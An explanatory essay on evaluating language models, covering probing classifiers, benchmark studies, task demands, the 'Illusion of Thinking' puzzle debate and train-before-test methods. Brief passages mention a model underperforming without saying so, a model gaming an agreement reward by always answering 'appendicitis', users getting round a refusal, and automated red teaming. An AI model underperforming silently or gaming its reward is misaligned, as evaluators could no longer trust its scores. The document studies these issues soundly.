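The simplest classifier is linear. For each label, it multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds the results to get a score. It then outputs the label with the highest score. Suppose the vector for "Met" is (2, −1, 0.5), the weights for "noun" are (1, −1, 0), and the weights for "verb" are (−1, 1, 2). The noun score is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 and the verb score is −2 − 1 + 1 = −2, so the classifier outputs "noun". Training adjusts the weights until the correct labels usually score highest.

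In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear classifier on vectors from the 2018 language model ELMo. The classifier labelled 97.2% of the words in new sentences correctly.

### What the classifier learns by itself

Most words nearly always have the same part of speech. If a classifier can tell from the vector that the word is "table", it can memorise that "table" is a noun, even if the language model doesn't represent nouns. Hewitt and Liang measured this memorisation with a control task, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label. "Table" might count as a verb in every sentence, and "run" as an adjective. No language model could have learned these labels beforehand, so the classifier has to memorise them.

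They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. The table compares the linear classifier with two small neural networks, which can learn more complicated rules.

| Classifier | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

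The large network memorised nearly all the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the network made memorising harder and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. A linear classifier was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network with random weights, a difference too small to show much benefit from training. Its selectivity differed more, at 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one, which suggests that the classifier relied less on recognising individual words when it used the trained layer.

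*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks can be trivial because they give each word a single fixed label, which removes the ambiguity of real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the vectors came from an untrained model. A selectivity score therefore depends on how easily the vectors reveal which word they represent, as well as on the classifier's capacity to memorise. Control tasks nevertheless remain a common baseline, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, recommends comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on them. Researchers have not agreed on how complex a probe should be, so *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports results for both linear classifiers and small networks.

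The test data can make memorising easier too. Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined 17 probing datasets and found that in one part-of-speech dataset, a classifier could answer 98% of the test items from memory, because each of those words had appeared in the training data with only one label. In a dataset for classifying the relation between two nouns, the figure was 3%.

They then removed the repeated items, which a classifier could answer from memory. On the Penn Treebank, a small network had been about 97% accurate using vectors from BERT and about 83% accurate using vectors from an untrained copy. On the remaining items, its accuracy was 84% and 49%, so the trained model's advantage grew from 14 points to 35. Even without the repeated items, a linear classifier deciding whether one word depends grammatically on another was 64% accurate with the trained BERT and 63% with the untrained one.

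### Holmes

Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) reviewed 274 probing studies and found that only three models had been probed on more than a fifth of the tasks. Their benchmark, *Holmes*, brings this scattered research together in 208 datasets on morphology (the form of words), syntax (the structure of sentences), semantics (meaning), reasoning (such as detecting a negation) and discourse (how parts of a text relate). For each dataset, they trained linear classifiers on vectors from a model's last layer, using five random starting points. They tested 59 models and ranked them by winning rate, the percentage of comparisons in which a model outscored another.

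The classifiers did better on morphology and syntax than on the other three types. In the two model families that came in many sizes, winning rates rose with size. The rates for morphology and syntax rose abruptly at about half a billion parameters in one family and a billion in the other, while the rates for the other types rose more steadily.

Architecture also made a large difference. Encoders, such as BERT, read a whole sentence at once, while decoders, such as GPT-2 and most chatbots, read from left to right. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, encoders had a winning rate of 52% and decoders 21%. Even Llama 2, a decoder with 70 billion parameters, did not match the 110-million-parameter BERT in tests on the parts of speech of very common words.

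This is weak evidence that decoders are worse at grammar. When a decoder computes its vector for "Met" in "The Met is closing soon", it has not yet processed "is", so the vector can't contain that clue. The choice of layer may also matter. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that the last layer gives only a partial picture, and later work on sentence structure found that probes usually do best on layers nearer the middle.

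Instruction tuning changed the winning rate by an average of +10% for morphology, +5% for syntax, +4% for reasoning, −1% for discourse and −3% for semantics. The changes varied widely across 11 comparisons, from −8% to +41% for morphology and from −13% to +13% for discourse. This variation is too large to support Waldis and colleagues' conclusion that tuned models get better at mimicking language than at understanding it.

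Waldis and colleagues also compared their probing rankings on the BLiMP sentence pairs with rankings from HELM, where models responded to written instructions. The two rankings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.05). They argue that probing is indispensable because prompted answers also depend on how well a model follows instructions. But most of the prompted scores were worse than guessing, so they were a poor standard for judging the probes. A fairer comparison would use the probabilities that the models assign to the two sentences in each pair.

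### "Mechanisms vs. Outcomes"

Few researchers have used Holmes since. Only one of the 337 articles that Graichen and colleagues reviewed used it, although their review stops in July 2025. Probing has also become less common. The number of probing studies of BERT-like models in the review fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after Belinkov's critical survey. Researchers have turned to whether the information that probes find is related to what models do.

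Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models whose vectors reveal more about sentence structure also do better on BLiMP, a comparison that Holmes lacked. Their study, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, covered 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, 21 of them decoders.

Their probes looked for dependency trees, diagrams that link each word to the word it depends on. In "Many girls insulted themselves", the tree links "many" to "girls", and both "girls" and "themselves" to "insulted". "Many" is therefore two links from "insulted" and three from "themselves". The main probe, called a structural probe, learns a matrix *B* that makes distances between vectors match distances in the tree:

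links between words *i* and *j* ≈ ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

Here *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the two words' vectors, and the double bars denote length. To recover a tree, the researchers connect all the words using the set of links with the smallest total predicted distance. The score is the share of true links recovered, so recovering two of the three links in the example gives 67%. A variant called the orthogonal probe restricts the form of the matrix. A third probe predicts which word each word depends on, which also gives the direction of the link.

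Agarwal and colleagues trained the probes on the Penn Treebank, chose the best layer for each model, and applied the probes to BLiMP's grammatical sentences. They then fitted a straight line that predicts a model's accuracy on the sentence pairs from its tree score.

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Variance explained (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 4.9% |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 3.5% |
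| Word it depends on | 0.000 | 0.998 | none |

A slope of 0.133 predicts that a model with a tree score 10 points higher will score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if there were no relationship. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and none of the three slopes met that threshold.

The tree scores also didn't predict accuracy on subject–verb agreement, which should depend heavily on sentence structure. They were significantly related to accuracy in only one BLiMP category, agreement between reflexive pronouns and the nouns they refer to, and only for two of the three probes. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this was a coincidence, because a control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms. They had trained that probe to recover similarities between words of the same part of speech, which involves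 no sentence structure.

The comparison of 32 models is too small to rule out a moderate relationship. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, but with 32 models a correlation has to exceed about 0.35 to be statistically significant.

The results for individual sentences are harder to explain away. For four difficult sets of pairs, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe found the crucial link, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model preferred the right sentence. In three of the sets, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60% of the time for most models. If the probe succeeds with probability *p* and the model with probability *q*, unrelated outcomes would match with probability

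*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

With *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.5, that is 50%, so a match rate in this range is about what we would expect if finding the link were unrelated to getting the pair right. Only eight of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher tree scores on the pairs they got right than on those they got wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests remain the gold standard for syntactic knowledge. A good tree score cannot replace testing the model on sentence pairs. Models may still represent syntax in a form that these linear probes miss, so the study does not show that they manage without it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

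The choice of property may matter too. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026) probed 25 models for whether a sentence is grammatical, instead of for its syntax tree. The probe has almost no capacity to memorise. It averages the vectors of the grammatical sentences, subtracts the average for the ungrammatical ones, and classifies a new sentence by which way its vector points along that difference. Li and Kim counted a probe as successful only if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by at least 5%.

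Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separated clearly in the models' internal activity, and a probe fitted to one kind of error often worked on others and, to some degree, in other languages. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a probe trained on BLiMP was nearly perfect on a separate set of synthetic sentences. Success on new kinds of sentences is good evidence against memorisation, but it does not show whether the models use this information when they predict words.

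### Decodable, used and successful

A classifier may extract information that a model doesn't use, and the model may still fail a task when it does use the information. In "The boy that holds the keys", for example, the model's vectors may reveal whether each noun is singular or plural, while its choice of verb depends on something else. The model may also match the verb to "keys" instead of "boy" and write "go" instead of "goes". An intervention would then show that the model uses grammatical number, even though it fails a behavioural test.

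In causal probing, researchers change the model's internal numbers. In one study described by Graichen and colleagues, researchers pushed the internal activity of the model Gemma 2B for Spanish sentences towards that for English ones, and the predicted verb switched between singular and plural. Kumon and Yanaka scaled the activity of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that combine information from different words, and measured the effect on BLiMP. The gains in subject–verb agreement all came from sentences with a distracting phrase between subject and verb. Only 19% of the studies in Graichen and colleagues' review intervened on the model.

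*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether the category above a given concept could be decoded from a model's vectors, and whether changing the vectors along the directions used for decoding would change the model's predictions. Two Llama models scored fairly high on both tests. Qwen3 14B often had reasonable decoding accuracy, but changing its vectors had only a weak effect on its predictions. A probing score alone would not have shown this difference between the models.

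### Benchmark Profiling

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) used interventions to study which abilities benchmarks require. They chose ten abilities, including deductive, quantitative and spatial reasoning, recall of facts, and recall of details from a passage. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

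To find the weights that matter for an ability, Kim and colleagues calculated an importance score for each weight:

importance = |gradient × weight|

The gradient measures how quickly the model's error on that ability's questions changes as the weight changes. Multiplying it by the weight gives a rough estimate of how much the error would change if the weight became zero. The researchers then set the most important 1.024% of the weights to zero, considering only layers that process each word's vector separately. When they included the attention layers, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77% to 9% and the model wrote repetitive nonsense.

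They repeated this for each ability and ran the ten damaged models on ten benchmarks. The Ability Impact Score is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that it loses:

impact = (original accuracy − accuracy after damage) / (original accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

If a model's score falls from 75% to 70% on questions with four options, the impact is 5/(75 − 25), or 10%. The table shows some of the published scores. ARC-Challenge has school science questions, NQ-Open has factual questions with no passage to read, and MBPP has short programming tasks.

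| Ability disabled | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | NQ-Open | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 6.0% | 1.2% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Recall of facts | 9.1% | 0.8% | 8.6% | 10.9% |
| Recall from a passage | 7.2% | 2.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% | 2.9% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Analogical reasoning | 8.3% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 10.9% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities, and that a label such as "mathematics" describes them poorly. On GSM8K, disabling quantitative reasoning reduced performance less than disabling factual recall did.

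Another explanation is that the method did not isolate the abilities. Disabling recall from a passage lowered scores on NQ-Open, which has no passages, slightly more than disabling recall of facts did. Supposedly removing the model's factual knowledge barely lowered its scores on school science questions. On MBPP, all ten kinds of damage lowered scores by between 9% and 13%, as one might expect if they had all weakened the model in much the same way. The questions used to select the weights were all multiple-choice and written by the same author, so some of those weights may serve to read such questions and pick an option.

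Small differences between scores are also unreliable, because the published figures are inconsistent. Disabling quantitative reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 77.3% to 74.2%, which the formula converts to an impact of 4.0%, but the reported impact is 6.0%. For recall from a passage on NQ-Open, the published accuracies imply an impact of 33%, but the reported impact is 8.8%. Kim and colleagues also report that removing irrelevant abilities can help, but the largest such effect, on the logic benchmark LogiQA, was about 1% of the model's advantage over guessing, or less than one percentage point of accuracy.

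Their checks do not establish whether the abilities are separate. Ten volunteers matched sample questions to the intended ability 92% of the time, which shows that people can recognise what the questions are meant to test, but is not evidence about the weights. Profiles from three models had an average similarity of 0.64 on an index from 0 to 1, and every comparison exceeded 0.5, but unrelated profiles would usually exceed 0.5 too. Kim and colleagues accept that the abilities overlap, as human abilities do, and aim only for each set of questions to be linked most strongly to its own ability.

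Even that modest aim needs a direct test. Researchers could disable the weights for quantitative reasoning, run the model on new questions for all ten abilities, and check whether performance drops most on the quantitative ones. They could then repeat this for the other nine abilities. To measure the effect of general damage, they could disable equally many weights that matter for ordinary text but were not selected for any ability. They could also count how many weights the ten sets share, much as Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured the overlap between kinds of grammatical agreement.

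## Changing the test conditions to see whether a failure is real

When a model fails a test, evaluators can change the conditions to see whether it can succeed. They might simplify the instructions, offer a choice of answers, allow more computation or train the model briefly on similar questions.

Researchers change the test conditions after a failure because successes and failures are not equally informative. A model that passes a test which rules out guessing, shortcuts and contamination very probably has the ability, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have misread the prompt or run out of room for its answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis.

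Removing obstacles unrelated to an ability makes a failure much stronger evidence that a model lacks it. Suppose that models with the ability pass an item only 60% of the time because its format is awkward, and models without the ability pass it 5% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model has the ability by 0.60/0.05, or 12, while a failure divides them by only 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. If a clearer format raises the 60% to 98% and leaves the 5% unchanged, a failure divides the odds by 0.95/0.02, or about 48. A pass is strong evidence only if good controls keep models without the ability from passing often. If those models pass half the time by guessing, a pass on the awkward version multiplies the odds by just 1.2.

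### What a model would do if it tried

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Philosophers have long analysed human abilities this way. A sleeping pianist can still play the piano, in the sense that she would succeed if she woke up and tried. Similarly, a model that fails under one set of conditions might succeed under better ones.

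It is hard to say what it means for a language model to try. In practice, an evaluator can only create conditions that seem likely to make it try, such as clear instructions and a few examples. An ability may stay hidden if the evaluator tests too few conditions, but if any condition is allowed, the account can't distinguish models that have the ability from those that don't, because nearly every model would count as having it when the prompt contains the answer.

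An older objection concerns people who can't try. Someone with a severe fear of spiders might succeed in picking one up if she tried, but be unable to make herself try. A model trained to refuse questions about explosives is a similar case. A safety evaluator would want to count its knowledge of explosives as an ability because a user might get around the refusal, but a customer who only ever gets refusals has less reason to count it.

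"Reliably" needs a definition too. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a model as capable of a task if its probability of solving it within a given computing budget exceeds a chosen threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. If a model solves a problem in 30% of its tries, the probability is well above practically zero, but whether the model "can" solve the problem depends on the threshold.

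### Task demands

Developmental psychologists face the same problem when they test children. A task demand is anything difficult that a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure, such as remembering a long question. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when somebody names it, well before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand.

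*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) distinguishes task demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while turning the sums into word problems adds task demands even if the arithmetic stays the same.

They tested 13 open base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using a more and a less demanding method for each of four abilities:

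| Ability | More demanding | Less demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies between rows of digits | Write the missing digits | Choose among given answers |
| Resisting an intuitive wrong answer | Write the answer | Choose between the right and the intuitive answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Give the word a high probability |
| Recognising grammatical sentences | Answer a question about which sentence is better | Give the better sentence a higher probability |

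The less demanding method generally gave better results, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. The effect of model size on the gap was statistically significant for every ability except resisting intuitive answers. Hu and Levy had already shown that asking a model about grammar can hide what its probabilities reveal. The new finding is that demanding tests lower weaker models' scores more, so they can exaggerate the difference between a small model and a large one.

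Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training. Its abilities to solve analogies and predict words both appeared earlier with the less demanding method. An ability that seems to emerge suddenly at a certain size or stage of training may therefore have been present earlier, before the model could cope with the demands of the test.

The comparisons between writing and choosing are weaker evidence than the other two. A model that knows nothing will choose correctly between two answers half the time, but it will almost never write the correct one by chance. This alone produces a gap between the two scores, and the gap is larger for less able models. The grammar comparison doesn't have this problem, because guessing scores 50% with either method. Some small models scored near 50% when asked which sentence was better but well above it when judged by the probabilities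 they assigned to the sentences, which is good evidence of a hidden ability.

### The same practice as people

Comparisons between people and language models are often unfair because the people get more help. Andrew Lampinen (2023) examined one such comparison, which involved sentences with nested clauses, such as "The actors that the dog scares wave". Earlier researchers had concluded that models handled these structures less reliably than people, but only the people had received instructions and training.

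The original comparison had given training only to the people. Lampinen gave large models a simple prompt that contained much less material than that training, and they consistently outperformed the people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. His reanalysis of the human data also suggested that people might have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at the start.

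### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a group at Apple that included several of the researchers behind GSM-Symbolic reported a failure they considered fundamental. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder without changing their rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
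| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored close to zero on hard ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models' reasoning started to get shorter, although most were well below their 64,000-token limit. Including the solution method in the prompt hardly helped with Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the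 models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, objected that the collapse came from the test. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, and listing them for 13 takes about 82,000, which exceeds the token limit. Some models also cut their answers short, saying this was to avoid excessive length. The River Crossing test wrongly gave models a score of zero for failing to solve puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

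When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one. He ran only a few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models have probably seen many times. The result shows that the models could state the method, but it is weak evidence that they could work it out themselves.

In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles, but defended their conclusion. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which require only 127 or 255 moves. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40, long before any length limit. In River Crossing, the models mostly failed with just three pairs. The researchers also rejected the use of programs because they wanted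 to test whether a model could carry out the steps itself.

The reply rules out the output limit as the main explanation, and Lawsen himself had noted that the collapse came well before the limit. But the reply does not show that reasoning collapsed. A small, constant chance of error on each move can make scores fall steeply, because one illegal move spoils the whole solution. The table assumes that a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others.

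| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This simple account can't be the whole explanation, because it predicts that the first mistake will come at about the same move however many disks there are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a more elaborate version. They propose that small errors build up in the attention mechanism and that the model writes a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One, *r*, measures the noise, and the other, *q*, is roughly the number of directions in which the model could go wrong. When *q* is 2, the formula reduces to

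accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. With *r* = 0.001, accuracy is almost 100% at length 10, 67% at length 30 and 10% at length 100. The full formula matched the accuracy of three models on most of eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, though it failed completely in one case. The match supports an explanation based on accumulating errors, but not this particular mechanism, because a version with different assumptions about how the errors accumulate fitted about as well.

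### Retesting the puzzles

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) retested two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, so no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so output length was not the only obstacle. Results were worse when two copies of the model worked together, because they often moved disks back and forth without breaking the rules or making progress.

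Results on River Crossing changed greatly once the researchers used only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved versions with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across and bring the boat back each time, which keeps everyone with their own agent. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs but very little planning. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires, and a graph of accuracy against puzzle size can be misleading.

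Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went much further with Tower of Hanoi. Their system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It asked for one move at a time, discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, such as faulty formatting, and sampled further answers until one move was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one plausible wrong move, the vote is right with probability

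1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

For *p* = 0.99, a lead of three votes results in about one error per million moves, which gives a 34% chance of completing the puzzle perfectly. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. Small models without special training in reasoning were good enough.

The million moves are strong evidence that models can choose the right move when they see only the current step. They are weak evidence that a model could plan the whole solution, because the system's success also depended on people dividing the task into steps and designing the voting. Apple's results show that several models from early 2025 could not reliably produce long solutions alone. This limitation matters for some uses, but it is much narrower than an inability to reason.

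### Training before testing

A model may also fail because it has had less practice than its competitors at the kind of question in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish such practice from contamination. Training a model on many multiple-choice questions does not leak the test, but it does prepare the model better for a multiple-choice benchmark. They propose giving every model the same practice before testing it.

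The researchers compared 56 base models, divided into older and newer at November 2023. With the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from chance.

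Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, fine-tuning only some of the older models gave them a lead over the rest similar to that of the newer models, and fine-tuning the rest as well removed it. In the second, the researchers changed the format of ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Newer models had no significant advantage when models were scored on the full text of each answer, but they had a large one when the same questions listed lettered options. Memorised answers would have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at handling lettered options.

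In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, which produced 1,464 models, and compared the rankings before and after fine-tuning. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

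| | Without training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Agreement among mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Agreement of NQ-Open with the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Variance explained by the first component | 70% | 86% |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank 76% of model pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.76 means 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Much of the disagreement between ordinary rankings therefore seems to come from unequal preparation, and this weakens one argument that there are many separate abilities.

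Fine-tuning could have made the models more alike. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was too recent to be in their training data. For base models, the rankings on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards (0.78), so the final rankings reflected something already present before fine-tuning. The agreement was weaker for instruction-tuned models (0.51), as one might expect, because instruction tuning tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text.

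Other features of the study favour agreement. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which strengthens a general factor. The researchers also excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Those could have been the benchmarks where models differ most in what they can learn.

A ranking made with this method shows which model would do best after being adapted to a task. That helps a company that plans to fine-tune a model, but a company that will use one without fine-tuning it needs the ordinary score. The method is also often hard to apply, because many newer benchmarks have no training questions and some commercial providers don't let outsiders fine-tune their models easily.

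Equal training might also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, equal training creates a situation in which the ranking reflects the models' underlying quality and no developer gains by being the only one to change strategy. According to the same analysis, no such situation exists under current benchmarks.

### Practice without a training set

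Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, developed a version that needs only one labelled example. The first stage trains the model on that example and rewards correct answers, which mainly teaches it the format. In the second stage, the model answers each test question many times without seeing the correct answer, and is rewarded for responses that match its most common answer.

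The correlation between model rankings on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Scores on a medical diagnosis benchmark also rose, from 21.9% to 42.3% for Gemma-3-1B and from 69.4% to 86% for MedGemma-3-4B. Two small Qwen models were about as accurate as doctors. The first stage was essential for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Without it, the model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of cases, because giving the same answer every time guarantees agreement.

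Wang and Heckel also compared a mathematical base model with versions that other researchers had trained to reason. In the published results, the trained versions led by an average of 27 points. After the practice, the base model nearly matched most of them, but one trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 still led. The 27-point gap comes from several research groups' own reports, so differences in testing may explain part of it. The new tests limited answers to about 3,000 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length.

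Training a model on the test questions sounds like cheating, even without the answers, so the researchers trained it on half of a benchmark and tested it on the other half. The scores were almost the same. This training method is unsuitable for tasks such as programming, where two correct answers can look quite different.

### Does training reveal an ability or create it?

When a model scores higher after further training, the amount and kind of training provide some evidence of whether it already had the ability. A model could learn a good deal of mathematics from 600,000 problems, so a higher score afterwards does not show that it could do the mathematics before. It could learn very little from one example, so a higher score after that is better evidence that it already could.

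Rewarding a model for its most common answer also adds no outside information about what is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of two wrong answers 30% of the time. This training can push the right answer towards 100%. If the right answer starts at 30% and a wrong one at 40%, the same training can push accuracy towards zero. An improvement therefore suggests that the right answer was often already the most common one, though the model may also have learned to calculate more carefully.

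Another check is to have the model attempt each problem many times before training. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its tries has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. If training raises that rate to 90%, it has made the model more reliable at something it could already do. If the model never succeeded in thousands of tries before training, the training more plausibly created a new ability. The check works badly for multiple-choice questions, because a model guessing at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries.

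Shojaee and colleagues compared ordinary and reasoning models on mathematics problems before turning to puzzles. On a benchmark of 500 problems, ordinary models allowed repeated attempts solved about as many as reasoning models using the same total number of tokens. On the harder AIME competition problems, the reasoning models did better, especially on the 2025 edition. Reasoning training may have created an ability that the harder problems require, or both kinds of model may have seen more of the older problems in training.

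A model can improve dramatically without learning a new skill. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the task 3% of the time. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the task 60% of the time. Training can also teach a shortcut, such as giving stock answers to negated questions.

### Eliciting the best performance

Elicitation means changing the prompts, examples, tools, number of attempts or training to get a model's best performance. Safety evaluators need it to find out what a determined user could achieve. Someone choosing a model for ordinary customers also needs to know how it performs with the default settings.

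Tools change which abilities a test measures. A model that can run a program doesn't need to do long calculations itself, so its score depends more on whether it understands the problem. Extra attempts help most when there is a way to identify the successful one, such as running automatic tests on a program or taking a majority vote.

More computation can make a great difference on some tasks but not others, as the symbolic and visual questions in Humanity's First Exam showed. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests spatial abilities with interactive versions of the puzzles that websites use to block automated programs. It ran four models on 125 tasks at every available effort level, and higher effort helped only some of the models.

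*TuringSpace* also compared ten models at medium effort. The stronger models devoted a larger share of their thinking to the hardest quarter of the tasks, though they did not think more overall. Weaker models thought for almost as long about easy tasks as about hard ones. A larger thinking allowance may therefore do little for a model that uses it on easy tasks, and an evaluator who tests only one setting can't tell whether a failure would persist at another. A model may also perform below its ability without any statement of this in its output.

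## Using language models to write tests and search for abilities

Better test conditions help only with abilities that somebody has thought to test, and writing tests by hand takes time. *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that a person needs about an hour to write five to seven sentence templates covering one or two abilities, and up to two days for a full set. Language models can write items much faster, and they may produce tests that the evaluator would not think of.

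In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to search for prompts that made other language models give harmful answers, a practice known as red teaming. Later methods search for abilities and weaknesses of any kind.

### Automated Capability Discovery

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, have one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The two can be the same model. The procedure repeats these steps thousands of times:

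1. The scientist reads a random sample of the tasks found so far. The collection starts with trivial ones, such as repeating "Hello, world!"
2. It proposes a new family of tasks as a short program, with instructions, specific examples and a scoring method. It also checks how easily the subject solves them and adjusts the difficulty.
3. A program finds the most similar tasks in the collection, and the scientist drops the proposal unless it is "interestingly new" by comparison.
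4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. A program scores the answers if only one is correct, and GPT-4o judges the rest.
5. The tasks join the collection, as a capability if the subject consistently solves them and as a failure if it consistently does not.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks at about $0.10 each. The tasks fell into 25 groups, from logic puzzles and programming to the interpretation of legal texts.

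One unexpected success was a 17-clue variant of Einstein's riddle, a puzzle about who lives in which house. Lu and colleagues could not find this version online. GPT-4o unexpectedly failed a simple editing task. Asked to reverse the word order of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat", it did the first two but left "Dog" in place.

Another example published as a success is doubtful. GPT-4o had to identify a solid object from three views, and it answered that the object was a square pyramid. But the side view gives a total height of 5 units, which is inconsistent with the front view, so no object fits the description. GPT-4o's answer repeats the inconsistency by giving the pyramid a height of 3 units and a total height of 5.

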